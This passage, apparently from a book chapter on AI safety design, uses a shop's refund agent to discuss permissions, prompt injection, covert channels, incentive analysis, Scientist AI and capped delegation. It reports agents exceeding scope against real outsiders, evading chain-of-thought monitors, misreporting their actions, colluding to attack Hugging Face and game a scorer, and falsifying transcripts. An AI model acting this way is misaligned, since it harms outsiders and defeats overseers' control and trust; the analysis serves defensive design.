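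A shop can apply the principle without predicting how a program will go wrong. If the refund system has no access to the payroll, the shop needn't ask whether a bug, a dishonest customer or an odd goal might lead the system to change a salary. But the shop does have to know what the job needs, which is harder for an AI agent than for a payroll program because people use agents partly when they can't list the steps in advance. A manager who has had to grant three extra permissions in a week may grant the next ten at once, without checking whether the job needs them.

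The simplest way to limit a system is to list the tools it may use. The list limits little if it includes a very broad tool, such as one that runs any code the model writes, because that tool can stand in for many others. Permission to write to customers is also broader than it looks, because a message can cost a company money even if the system has no access to its funds. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger several hundred dollars in compensation after its website's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling.

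A spending limit fails in a similar way when the system causes a loss without using the payment function. Read-only access stops the system from changing the records it consults, though reading can have side effects. A *sandbox*, an isolated environment in which a program can run without reaching other machines, limits many actions at once. But an agent that has to download software or consult a website needs an opening in the sandbox, and the designers must limit what it can do through that opening.

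The timing of the check matters for any limit. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the computer to check every access to every object, and they distrusted reusing an earlier answer, since the permission may have changed. For the shop, this means checking a refund just before paying it. The customer may have got his money back from his bank since the system first looked at the kettle claim. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought the system should refuse by default. If a designer then forgets a case, the system blocks a legitimate action, which people will notice and report, whereas the same oversight in a system that permits by default can go unnoticed for years.

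Even a perfect check can approve the wrong action, because it confirms only that the system has permission, and someone else may be directing the system. Norm Hardy described an early case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A compiler, a program that translates other programs, had permission to write in the directory where it recorded statistics, which also held the company's billing file. A user who had no right to touch that file named it as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing data. Similarly, the shop's customers can't issue refunds, but anyone who persuades the system to issue one is in effect using its permission. The $100 limit doesn't prevent this, but it keeps each such refund small.

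Permissions work best for actions that software can recognize and measure, such as a payment, which has an amount and a recipient. Software can't as easily tell whether a message amounts to a promise, or whether a search for evidence has turned into harassment of a customer. In those cases the shop depends on how the model behaves.

### Training the system to stay within its scope

Developers also train models to do what the user authorized and to ask before doing more. A model that has learned this well could recognize an excessive action that no one had thought to forbid. Evidence from 2026 indicates that the training helps some models a lot, but that developers can't yet count on it.

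The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, learned this while comparing two simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the model makers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it did not think that models with alignment training (training to behave as people intend) clearly needed that instruction. As a result, almost nothing except the agents' own understanding of the task limited what they did on the open internet.

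In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agents did not try to break out of their virtual machines. The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic through general network monitoring, which AISI had not built to watch the evaluation, and stopped every run within an hour.

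Agents running Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the out-of-scope actions, in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of 35 runs. The other 44 runs, with five other models, had no such actions. These figures are poor estimates of how the models behave elsewhere. Some prompts were faulty and led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge by legitimate means. The runs also influenced each other, since one agent left public messages and materials that later agents found and used. Faulty prompts don't explain every case, though, because in some runs an agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed. AISI is also unsure to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

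The maintainer would have received the same malicious code whether or not the agent knew it was acting in the real world, though an agent that mistakes the real world for a test may be less alarming. AISI concluded that containment should not depend on a model complying with its boundaries. It is adding finer network access controls, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a run.

Training a model to stay within its scope can give uneven results from one model to the next, as OpenAI's successive models show. In its safety report for GPT-5.6, OpenAI found that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. The company then built a test of whether a model exceeds its scope when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time. Its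 successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in 0% of cases, OpenAI announced at the model's launch in September 2026.

That is a large improvement on the test, but it is the company's own test, and a measured failure rate of zero doesn't prove that the model never fails. If a model behaves well in 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 such trials, it could still be as high as about 0.3%, or three failures a day for a shop handling 1,000 similar claims a day. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives broader evidence from a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. On this wider range of tasks, GPT-6 Astra still received flags for more serious misbehaviour, though roughly half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol.

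The same document reports that GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor. Developers read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs of trouble. GPT-6 Astra had more control over this text and was less likely to include incriminating details in it. When testers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This weakens one way of checking whether its good behaviour on the tests is genuine, though it doesn't mean that the model hides things in ordinary use.

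The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at keeping to its scope. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model in October as planned. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model was willing to go beyond its original request without asking for directions. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. This second fault makes the first more serious, because a shop that relies on the system's own account may never learn of an unauthorized action.

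Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the problem as a trade-off. The model had got better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model could also carry on without asking the user and use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. One kind of training might produce both results. A developer who rewards an agent for getting past an expired link or a crashed program also wants it to stop at a missing permission, but to the agent all three are obstacles to finishing its task.

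OpenAI's tests caught the problem before the release, and the company delayed the release because of it. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. The article also cites an Axios report in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic described some of their unreleased models as more capable and harder to control. A company that builds a refund system on someone else's model should therefore repeat its own tests with every new version, because the new version may not keep to its scope as well as the old one.

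### Many limited systems together

So far the limits have applied to one system at a time. Suppose the shop has a second AI system that can change delivery addresses but cannot touch money. Each system looks safe enough alone. Together they could redirect a parcel to a stranger and then refund the buyer because it never arrived. If $R(A)$ stands for all the outcomes that someone could bring about with the action set $A$, then

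$$R(A_1) \cup R(A_2) \subseteq R(A_1 \cup A_2)$$

Two systems together can do everything that either could do alone, and often more, because some outcomes need an action from each. The shop can't find those outcomes by reviewing the two systems separately. They become a practical danger if the systems coordinate, if one person steers both, or if both happen to make mistakes that combine to produce one of these outcomes.

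OpenAI had this problem on a large scale in July 2026. It was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of target software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them fully isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened next. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days.

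About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to its servers. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a general way to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents put much of their effort into trying to bypass a check that OpenAI had never implemented.

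Neither the isolation nor the scope of the task stopped the agents. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly took part. That rate may not apply to all the agents, because these 533 had already joined an unauthorized board where most of the discussion was about cheating. Nobody knows how the thousands that never used the board would have behaved.

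The group also reached milestones that, according to METR, even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. This was partly because some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own results but would give the others information. Agents with little of their budget left were particularly useful for this, and other agents recruited them. An agent working alone has no reason to run such an experiment, because no other agent would be there to use what it learned. One agent handed out a large share of the work. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, nine had at some point received assignments from it, either directly or through others.

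By the end of the period METR studied, the cooperating agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and some of their coordination may have distracted them. The investigators relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read a very large set of records. The records themselves were not fully reliable either, because agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications METR saw were small, but it could not rule out having missed others. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, so the report doesn't settle whether better isolation would have been enough.

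The incident bears on a proposal by Eric Drexler, who wants people to get the benefits of very capable AI from many bounded systems. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", in which each system performs a particular task with limited time and resources. To plan a new railway, for instance, some systems might propose routes while others estimated costs or looked for dangers. People would choose a plan, and other systems would carry it out in stages that people could inspect. No system would need to handle the whole project or have a goal that lasted beyond its task. Drexler thinks systems organized this way could eventually do anything a single superintelligent agent could do.

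The systems might collude against the people they serve, but Drexler argues that designers can make this difficult. They can use systems with different training and different information, have some of them criticize the others, restrict communication between them, and prevent them from retaining memories of past interactions. Colluding systems would then have to include every system that might expose them, and find one another without being detected.

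The strength of this reply depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose three systems review a harmful plan, and each has a 10% chance of letting it through. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three let it through is 1 in 1,000. If they are copies that fail in the same cases, the chance is still 1 in 10, so the two extra reviewers add no protection.

The ExploitGym agents were much closer to copies than to independent reviewers. They ran on a few models from one company, many were seeking the same result from the same scorer, and they could communicate for days. Their task gave them no reason to report on each other. Drexler's arrangement would have differed on each of these points, so the incident doesn't refute it, but it does count against assuming that many agents with separate tasks will stay separate. A designer who expected each agent to pursue only its own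 score would not have predicted that some would give up their own chance of success for the group. OpenAI's plan also included restricted communication, one of Drexler's protections.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimize the mechanisms that several users share, because each one is a possible path for information between those users. This advice is hard to follow with AI, because a company saves money by running thousands of agents on the same model and equipment.

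After the incident, OpenAI reduced what its models can reach during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes with fewer privileges inside virtual machines, on clusters with no internet connection. The company now has teams of its strongest models try to escape these limits or contact agents they should be isolated from. It also monitors all internal use of models with tools, because it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

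A shop with several narrow systems can limit spending more simply, by applying its cap on the running total to the account they all pay from. The cap will hold whether or not the systems cooperate. The shop can also deal with the redirected parcel by requiring a person's approval for any refund on an order whose address changed after purchase. Both measures work because the shop knows which total or combination to look for. A group of agents has no shared account for its influence over people or its knowledge of other companies' weaknesses, so limits on these still have to apply to each agent separately.

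## Leaving open what the system can see

Designers who limit what a system may do must still decide how much to let it read. The formal argument for not restricting what it reads comes from decision theory, where free information never lowers the expected payoff of someone who decides alone.

### What free information is worth

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published a proof of this in 1967. Suppose a decision-maker has several options $a$, doesn't know which state $s$ the world is in, and will get a payoff $u(a,s)$. She can choose straight away, or first make an observation $E$, which will have some result $e$. The *value of information* is how much better she expects to do by looking first:

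$$\mathrm{VoI}(E)=\sum_e P(e)\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,u(a,s)\;-\;\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Good's theorem is that looking at the result before choosing never lowers the decision-maker's average payoff. She could always choose the option that looked best beforehand, whatever the result, and her average payoff would be the same as without looking. Choosing the best option for each result does at least as well on average, and does better if some result that might occur would make a different option strictly better.

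*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea further back, to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the proof to evidence that shifts probabilities without making anything certain. Most of what a shop learns is of this kind. For example, a blurred photograph of an empty box makes theft more likely but doesn't prove it.

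In the early 1950s, David Blackwell compared sources of information with each other. A source $F$ is a *garbling* of a source $E$ if someone who saw only $E$'s reports could produce $F$'s reports from them, adding random noise where necessary:

$$P(f\mid s)=\sum_e g(f\mid e)\,P(e\mid s)$$

Here $g(f\mid e)$ is the chance of reporting $f$ after seeing $e$, and it doesn't depend on the true state. Blackwell proved that $E$ is worth at least as much as $F$ in every decision problem if and only if $F$ is a garbling of $E$. A source that always gives the same report is a garbling of any other, so Good's theorem is a special case.

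A risk score that the shop calculates from a customer's history is a garbling of that history. A system that reads the whole history can therefore do at least as well as one that reads only the score, provided it can interpret the history. Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of sources unranked. If a credit agency sells the shop a score based on records the shop doesn't have, the history may be better for some decisions and the agency's score for others.

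The value of the history also depends on what the system may do with it. Suppose 1,000 customers each claim $85 for headphones, and 50 of the claims are false. The history flags 40 of the false claims and 10 of the honest ones. Refusing an honest customer costs the shop $200 in future business. An employee can check a claim for $6 of her time and, to keep the example simple, always gets it right. The table gives the shop's losses on all 1,000 claims if the system makes the best use of its options.

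| The system's options | Loss without the history | Loss with the history | Value of the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4,250 | $4,250 | $0 |
| Pay or refuse | $4,250 | $2,850 | $1,400 |
| Pay or escalate | $4,250 | $1,150 | $3,100 |

A system that can only pay gains nothing from the history, because it pays all 50 false claims whatever it reads. The formula then has only one option to maximize over, so its two terms are equal. Once the system can escalate, it sends the 50 flagged claims to the employee for a total of $300 and loses another $850 on the false claims that raised no flag. The history is now worth $3.10 a claim, even though the system still cannot refuse anyone.

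The value of the history depends on the employee's time being scarce. If a check cost $1, a shop without the history would do better to have her check every claim, and adding the history would save only 10 cents a claim. If her checks were free, the history would save nothing.

Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false and examines the proof's assumptions, several of which can fail for a refund system. The proof assumes that looking itself has no downside, but reading takes time and computation, and language models tend to use a fact less reliably when it sits in a very long text. The proof also assumes that looking doesn't change the situation, but if customers learn that three empty-box claims trigger a check, the dishonest ones may open new accounts.

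Good's decision-maker also revises her probabilities correctly, which nobody can guarantee of a language model, and she chooses for herself. When a biased agent has the information instead, the principal may do worse than if the agent had known less.

### Looking is also an act

The theorem treats looking and choosing as separate steps, but software often uses the same tools for both. To find out whether a courier has had thefts at its depot, the refund system has to send the courier a message, which may start an investigation. A search reveals to the search company what the system is working on. Opening some web addresses confirms an order or cancels a subscription. Some of AISI's agents reached outsiders through the internet access they had for downloading tools.

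A system that can look things up can also leak the data it holds. Butler Lampson described this as the *confinement problem* in 1973. In his example, a customer gives confidential data to a service program whose owner they don't trust. The program might save the data in a file or send the owner a message. It might also encode the data in its bill, or vary how heavily it uses the computer so that another program could read the changes in speed as a signal. Lampson called this last channel *covert* because it wasn't designed to carry information.

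His simplest remedy was total isolation, which forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Under a looser rule, it may call other programs, but any that the customer doesn't trust must also be confined. Even then, somebody has to find the covert channels and limit what the program can send through them.

If the refund system can open any web address it writes, it could put a customer's card number in the address, and the site's owner would read it in the visitor log. If the shop allows only a fixed list of 1,000 pages, each choice of page can still stand for three digits, so someone who watched the requests could reconstruct a 16-digit card number from six of them.

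Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a strict definition of a system without such leaks in 1982. One group of users is *noninterfering* with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. Write $w$ for the full sequence of inputs to the system, and $\mathrm{purge}_H(w)$ for the same sequence without the inputs from group $H$. Then $H$ doesn't interfere with group $L$ if, for every $w$,

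$$\mathrm{out}_L(w)=\mathrm{out}_L(\mathrm{purge}_H(w))$$

To protect secrets, let $H$ be the sources of private records and $L$ the outside world. To protect decisions from tampering, let $H$ be strangers who write to the system and $L$ the payment service. The definition then requires the shop to pay out the same amounts whatever strangers write.

The refund design can't satisfy either requirement in full. The history was worth $3.10 a claim because it changed what the system did, and noninterference forbids such changes wherever the other side can see them. If a record never affected the system's behaviour, it couldn't leak that way, but it also couldn't improve the system's decisions. The customer with the headphones learns something from the message that a colleague will look into his claim, since other customers get their money at once.

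The shop can still choose who sees the effects. It can let the history affect the file that goes to the employee, and send the customer a standard message that gives no reason. The customer then learns that something caused a delay, but can't work out what is in the shop's records. Designers who want to leave open what the system can see, but keep some of it secret, have to decide how much information each output may carry.

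### Text that can steer the reader

Since language models arrived, designers have had at least as much trouble with what goes into the system as with what leaks out. A customer could end his claim with a line that says a supervisor has already approved refunds on his last five orders. An employee would notice that the customer wrote it, but a language model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's words as one stream of text and may treat the customer's words as instructions. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Zhu and Cai note that it can redirect an agent that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. Such an agent has a very large action set.

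Good's assumption about revising probabilities fails here. A rational reader would treat the line as evidence about the customer, probably unfavourable, and would benefit from seeing it. The model may instead treat it as an order, so showing such a system more text can lower the shop's expected payoff, even though the text is free and the system has no goals of its own.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) ties what an agent may read to what it may do. Meta regards prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse it, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

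- A: it processes inputs that nobody can vouch for.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three should not work autonomously. Someone must approve what it does, or the developer must supply another reliable check.

Meta's example is an assistant that manages a person's email. A spam message contains instructions to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one stops it. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, run in a test environment with no private mail, or read everything but write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The third option restricts what the assistant can do without restricting what it can read.

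The refund system has all three properties because it reads claims from strangers, consults private records and pays out money. Applied literally, the rule would stop it from refunding the $38 kettle without an employee's approval, which would remove most of the reason for having the system. The shop can't stop reading customers' messages, and a system that couldn't see the history would miss the headphones claim.

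The shop might satisfy the rule with a fixed check in the payment software, which would confirm that the order exists, that the courier delivered it within the last thirty days, that the refund exceeds neither the price nor $100, and that the money goes back to the card used for the purchase. None of this depends on how persuasively the customer writes. The system would also see only the logged-in customer's records, so it couldn't reveal anyone else's to him. A successful injection could then get him at most a refund on his own order. Whether this is a "reliable means of validation" in Meta's sense depends on how much such fraud the shop can tolerate.

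The check also has to confirm who is asking, or the refund system becomes a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorized to do there.

Meta also lets an agent change its configuration during a session. The agent might begin by browsing the web without access to private data, then gain that access after permanently losing its ability to communicate. It must lose that ability first because text it read earlier may still influence it. This is close to Lampson's confinement, except that the limits apply only once the agent has something to leak.

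The rule is coarse, since a $1 refund and a transfer of the company's savings both count as changing something. Meta adds that it doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design that satisfies it can still fail if users confirm warnings without reading them. The rule is best seen as a test for one kind of attack, where it gives designers a reason to further limit what a system can do when they let it read more.

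### A reason to observe and a reason to control

Even when nobody tampers with its inputs, a system might change the things it observes because doing so improves its score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses *causal influence diagrams* to determine when a system has a reason to do this. These are graphs whose arrows run from causes to effects, with nodes for the system's decision and for its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the system sees that variable before choosing.

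One of their examples is a program that recommends posts to a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible. Its designers don't want it to manipulate his opinions. The graph has five nodes:

$$O_1\to M\to D\to O_2\to U,\qquad O_1\to O_2,\qquad D\to U$$

$O_1$ stands for the user's original opinions, $M$ for the program's estimate of them, $D$ for the posts it chooses, $O_2$ for the user's opinions after reading them, and $U$ for clicks. The program sees only $M$. Posts affect clicks directly, because some are more interesting than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions.

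We can test whether $O_1$ could be worth observing by adding an arrow from $O_1$ to $D$ and asking whether $O_1$ could still carry information about clicks once the program knows $M$ and has chosen its posts. It could, because the estimate $M$ may be wrong and the user's real opinions affect what he thinks later. Everitt and colleagues proved that this test finds every variable that the graph's structure alone can show to be worthless to observe.

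The program has a reason to control a variable only if the graph contains a directed path from the decision through the variable to the utility. No path leads from $D$ to $O_1$, so the program cannot gain by trying to change the user's original opinions, though it has a reason to learn them. $O_2$ lies on the path $D\to O_2\to U$, so the program may have what the paper calls an *instrumental control incentive* on the user's later opinions.

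Everitt and colleagues define this incentive by a hypothetical change. Suppose the best policy is to show an angry post, which the user clicks with a probability of 50%. Now imagine that he sees the same post but has the opinions that a calm post would have given him, and that the probability falls to 35%. The difference of 15 percentage points comes entirely from the effect on his opinions. In symbols, there is an incentive to control $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

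$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}^D]$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the system observes, and $U_{X_d}$ is the utility if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under $d$.

The program in this example has an incentive to influence $O_2$ even though it never observes $O_2$. Hiding a variable from a system doesn't remove an incentive to control it, because the incentive comes from the goal and from what the system's actions can affect. The paper proposes changing the goal instead. The designers train a separate model to predict how many clicks each post would get from the original user, and reward the program for predicted clicks. No path then runs from the posts through his later opinions to the reward, even if the program has a great deal of information about him.

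In the shop, past deliveries are like $O_1$. The refund decision comes too late to affect them, so the system has an incentive to read about them but none to alter them. A satisfaction score comes after the decision, so if the developers reward the system for high scores, it has an incentive to influence the customer's mood, perhaps by refunding too much. The customer's file is an intermediate case. If the system can edit the file and later checks rely on it, a path runs from its actions through the file to its later rewards. Read-only access removes that path.

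Everitt and colleagues point out that the graph can't show how strong an incentive is, and that designers have to know the causal relationships before they can draw it. The analysis assumes a system that chooses optimally for a known goal, which only roughly describes a language model. It also doesn't cover side effects. A program with no incentive to change people's opinions may still change them by accident, and then only a limit on its actions or a person who notices can help.

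### Scientist AI

If the incentive to control comes from having a goal and a path to it, a system with no goal could observe everything and have no reason to interfere. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates causal theories that might explain the available data. Its inference machine takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true.

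The proposal divides agency into three "pillars": intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness. Bengio's team claims that a system needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most escapes. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, has no goals by design, and can act only by reporting probabilities. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying principle as separating understanding, however deep, from preferences about how the world turns out. Aguirre's three properties lead to a similar division, but he would allow some systems that act.

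The design depends on separating data, such as the fact that a customer wrote "the box was empty", from possible explanations of that data, such as the box having been empty. An ordinary language model learns to produce the kind of thing customers write. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate how likely it is that the box was empty, and to treat the customer's motives as another possible explanation of the message. It would then treat instructions hidden in a message as data about what someone wrote, not as commands to follow.

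Proponents also want the system to average over theories instead of settling on one. Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, and one gives a proposed action a 40% chance of causing harm while the other gives it none. The system should report 20%. A network trained in the usual way might adopt the second theory and report zero, without indicating that another theory fit the data equally well.

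Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system by accident. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. The paper groups all possible predictors by how well they score in training. It then bounds the probability that training yields a dangerous one:

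$$\nu_t\{Q:\ Q\text{ is dangerous}\}\ \le\ C_{\mathrm{bad}}\times R_{\mathrm{shell}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, and $C_{\mathrm{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises the share at most a thousandfold, the probability is at most one in a million.

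Those numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small. To cause the harms they have in mind, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would reward it for this. The bound therefore doesn't cover harm that a single accidental error could cause. It also doesn't cover misuse, prompt injection, groups of interacting predictors, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor.

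This last exclusion matters because turning such a predictor into an agent is easy. A program can repeatedly ask it what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer and feed back the result. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges this and proposes using a second copy of Scientist AI to block harmful answers. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said he now believes the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics cited in the interview doubt that the approach is sound in practice and think it may arrive too late because leading AI systems are advancing quickly.

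Other critics question whether the predictor would lack agency. In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter objected that the line between agents and non-agents is too sharp. The commenter gave the example of a program trained to classify chess moves by quality, which becomes a chess player as soon as someone labels its outputs as moves. The commenter also thought that a very capable predictor would form hypotheses about itself and might be able to choose among several world models that all fit the data.

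A reply in the same discussion emphasized how a system is trained. It compared two extremes, a system that acts many times a second for years and is trained on a company's share price, and a system trained only on whether its answers match the data. Training selects the first for its effect on the world and the second for accuracy, so the second is much less likely to become an agent, even though people act on what it tells them. A third contributor noted that if agency makes a system more capable, a non-agentic system may need more computation to reach the same ability, and the extra computation may bring back some of the agency.

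The reply works best when a question has one right answer, but some predictions affect what they predict. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts that the bank is safe, they may leave their money there. Both predictions would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the system gives. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. That removes the choice, but the answer then describes a world in which nobody acts on it, so it may mislead the people who do. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also raises the difficulty of predicting the world with a system that can't model itself, and expects a successful version to have the same alignment failures as an agent.

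None of these objections rules out a more modest use, which the 2025 paper also proposes. Scientist AI could estimate the risk of each action that another, narrower system wants to take, and block the action or refer it to a person when the risk is too high. It would serve as the tripwire in the refund design. The paper requires the checking system to be at least as capable as the one it checks. A shop could easily arrange this for refunds, but a laboratory might not manage it for its most advanced model. Current language models can do the same job less reliably, and the paper recommends adapting them as a first step.

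### The argument from active inference

One argument made on a forum is that restricting a capable agent makes it more likely to go beyond its task, which is a stronger claim than the critics of Scientist AI make. The argument draws on *active inference*, a theory of the brain that Karl Friston and others developed. In this theory, an organism tries to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes, either by changing its expectations or by acting so that the world fits them. For example, a cold person can accept the temperature or light a fire.

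A language model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed while it works on a task. According to this argument, an agent built on such a model can't properly change itself, so it has to change its surroundings and will look for ways around any restriction it meets. Text it has read makes this worse, because the agent still treats a password it has found as something to use after the task is over. On this view, such agents resemble patients whom the neurologist François Lhermitte described in 1983. After damage to the frontal lobes, these patients picked up and used objects in front of them without being asked.

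Fixed weights don't prevent a model from revising its expectations, though. When the refund system reads about three earlier empty-box claims, it rates the next one as more likely to be false, even though its weights haven't changed. Active inference distinguishes forming a view of the present situation from the slower learning that changes the underlying model, and fixed weights block only the slower learning. It is also unclear why blocking one response should strengthen the other. Developers train language models to predict text and complete tasks, and nobody has shown that these models reduce a mismatch of Friston's kind while they run.

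OpenAI's tests are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument. GPT-6 Astra kept to its authorized target far more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had fixed weights during the test, so fixed weights can't explain the difference. Models also give up when they meet obstacles, sometimes earlier than their developers want, whereas according to the argument a sufficiently capable model will look for a way around them.

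A weaker version of this argument doesn't depend on a theory of the brain. Reading about a vulnerability gives an agent another possible action, and its training text often describes people who found a vulnerability and then used it. A system that reads more may therefore attempt more actions outside its remit. Good's theorem leaves out this possible drawback of letting a system see more, because it assumes a decision-maker who never acts on a fact just because she has seen it. But the number of such actions should also depend on what the system can do. For example, a refund system that reads a customer's home address can't send anyone there.

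Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same task and prohibitions while separately varying how much it reads and how many tools it has. For the refund design, the most useful result would be how often agents with long records and very few tools attempt forbidden actions. If those attempts rose with the length of the records, the shop would have a reason to hide part of the history as well as cap the payments.

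## Restricting actions compared with restricting information

A shop whose refund system pays too much can limit what the system pays or hide some of the information the system reads. Economists have a model for comparing these remedies. In its simplest version, limiting payments helps the shop, while hiding information by itself makes the shop worse off.

### The delegation problem

Around 1980, Bengt Holmström set out the problem of a principal who can't pay her biased, better-informed agent according to what it chooses, but can decide beforehand which actions to permit. The agent then takes the permitted action it likes best. Economists call the set of permitted actions the *delegation set*. A delegation set that allows everything up to some limit is a *cap*. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano (1991) studied agents whose bias changes with the circumstances, and Ricardo Alonso and Niko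 Matouschek (2008) used the model to study limits on a monopoly's prices.

In the standard case, the state θ is the refund the shop would choose if it knew all the facts. We can measure it in hundreds of dollars, so that θ = 0.45 means $45. Every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The system sees θ and the shop doesn't. If the system refunds an amount $a$, the losses are

$$(a-\theta)^2\ \text{for the shop}\qquad\text{and}\qquad (a-\theta-b)^2\ \text{for the system}$$

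The bias $b$ is the same for every claim, so with $b$ = 0.2 the system's preferred refund is always $20 more than the shop's. Because errors are squared, one error of $40 is as bad for the shop as four errors of $20. Nobody in the model reviews claims above the cap, although a real shop could pay for reviews of individual claims.

### The best cap

Under a cap $c$, the system refunds θ + $b$ when the cap allows it and $c$ when it doesn't. The cap therefore takes effect when θ is above $c-b$. For any cap between $b$ and 1, the shop's expected loss is

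$$L(c)=\int_0^{c-b} b^2\,d\theta+\int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = cb^2-\frac{2b^3}{3}+\frac{(1-c)^3}{3}$$

The derivative is $b^2-(1-c)^2$, which is negative for low caps and positive for high ones. It equals zero at $c = 1-b$, so this is the best cap as long as $b$ is below 1/2. Putting it back into the formula gives a loss of

$$b^2-\frac{4b^3}{3}$$

For a bias of $20, the best cap is $80. On claims that deserve less than $60, the system still overpays by $20. On the other 40% of claims, it hits the cap and pays $80. These claims deserve between $60 and $100, and $80 on average, so the cap is the amount the shop would choose if it knew only that the system would pay at least $80 without a cap. A lower cap would, on average, underpay the claims that hit it, and a higher cap would overpay them.

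*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this model to AI agents. Its results imply that no other set of permitted refunds, even one with gaps, does better here. This may not hold when the bias varies. For example, if a system reacts too little to the facts and pays about $50 on almost every claim, the shop may gain by forbidding mid-sized refunds.

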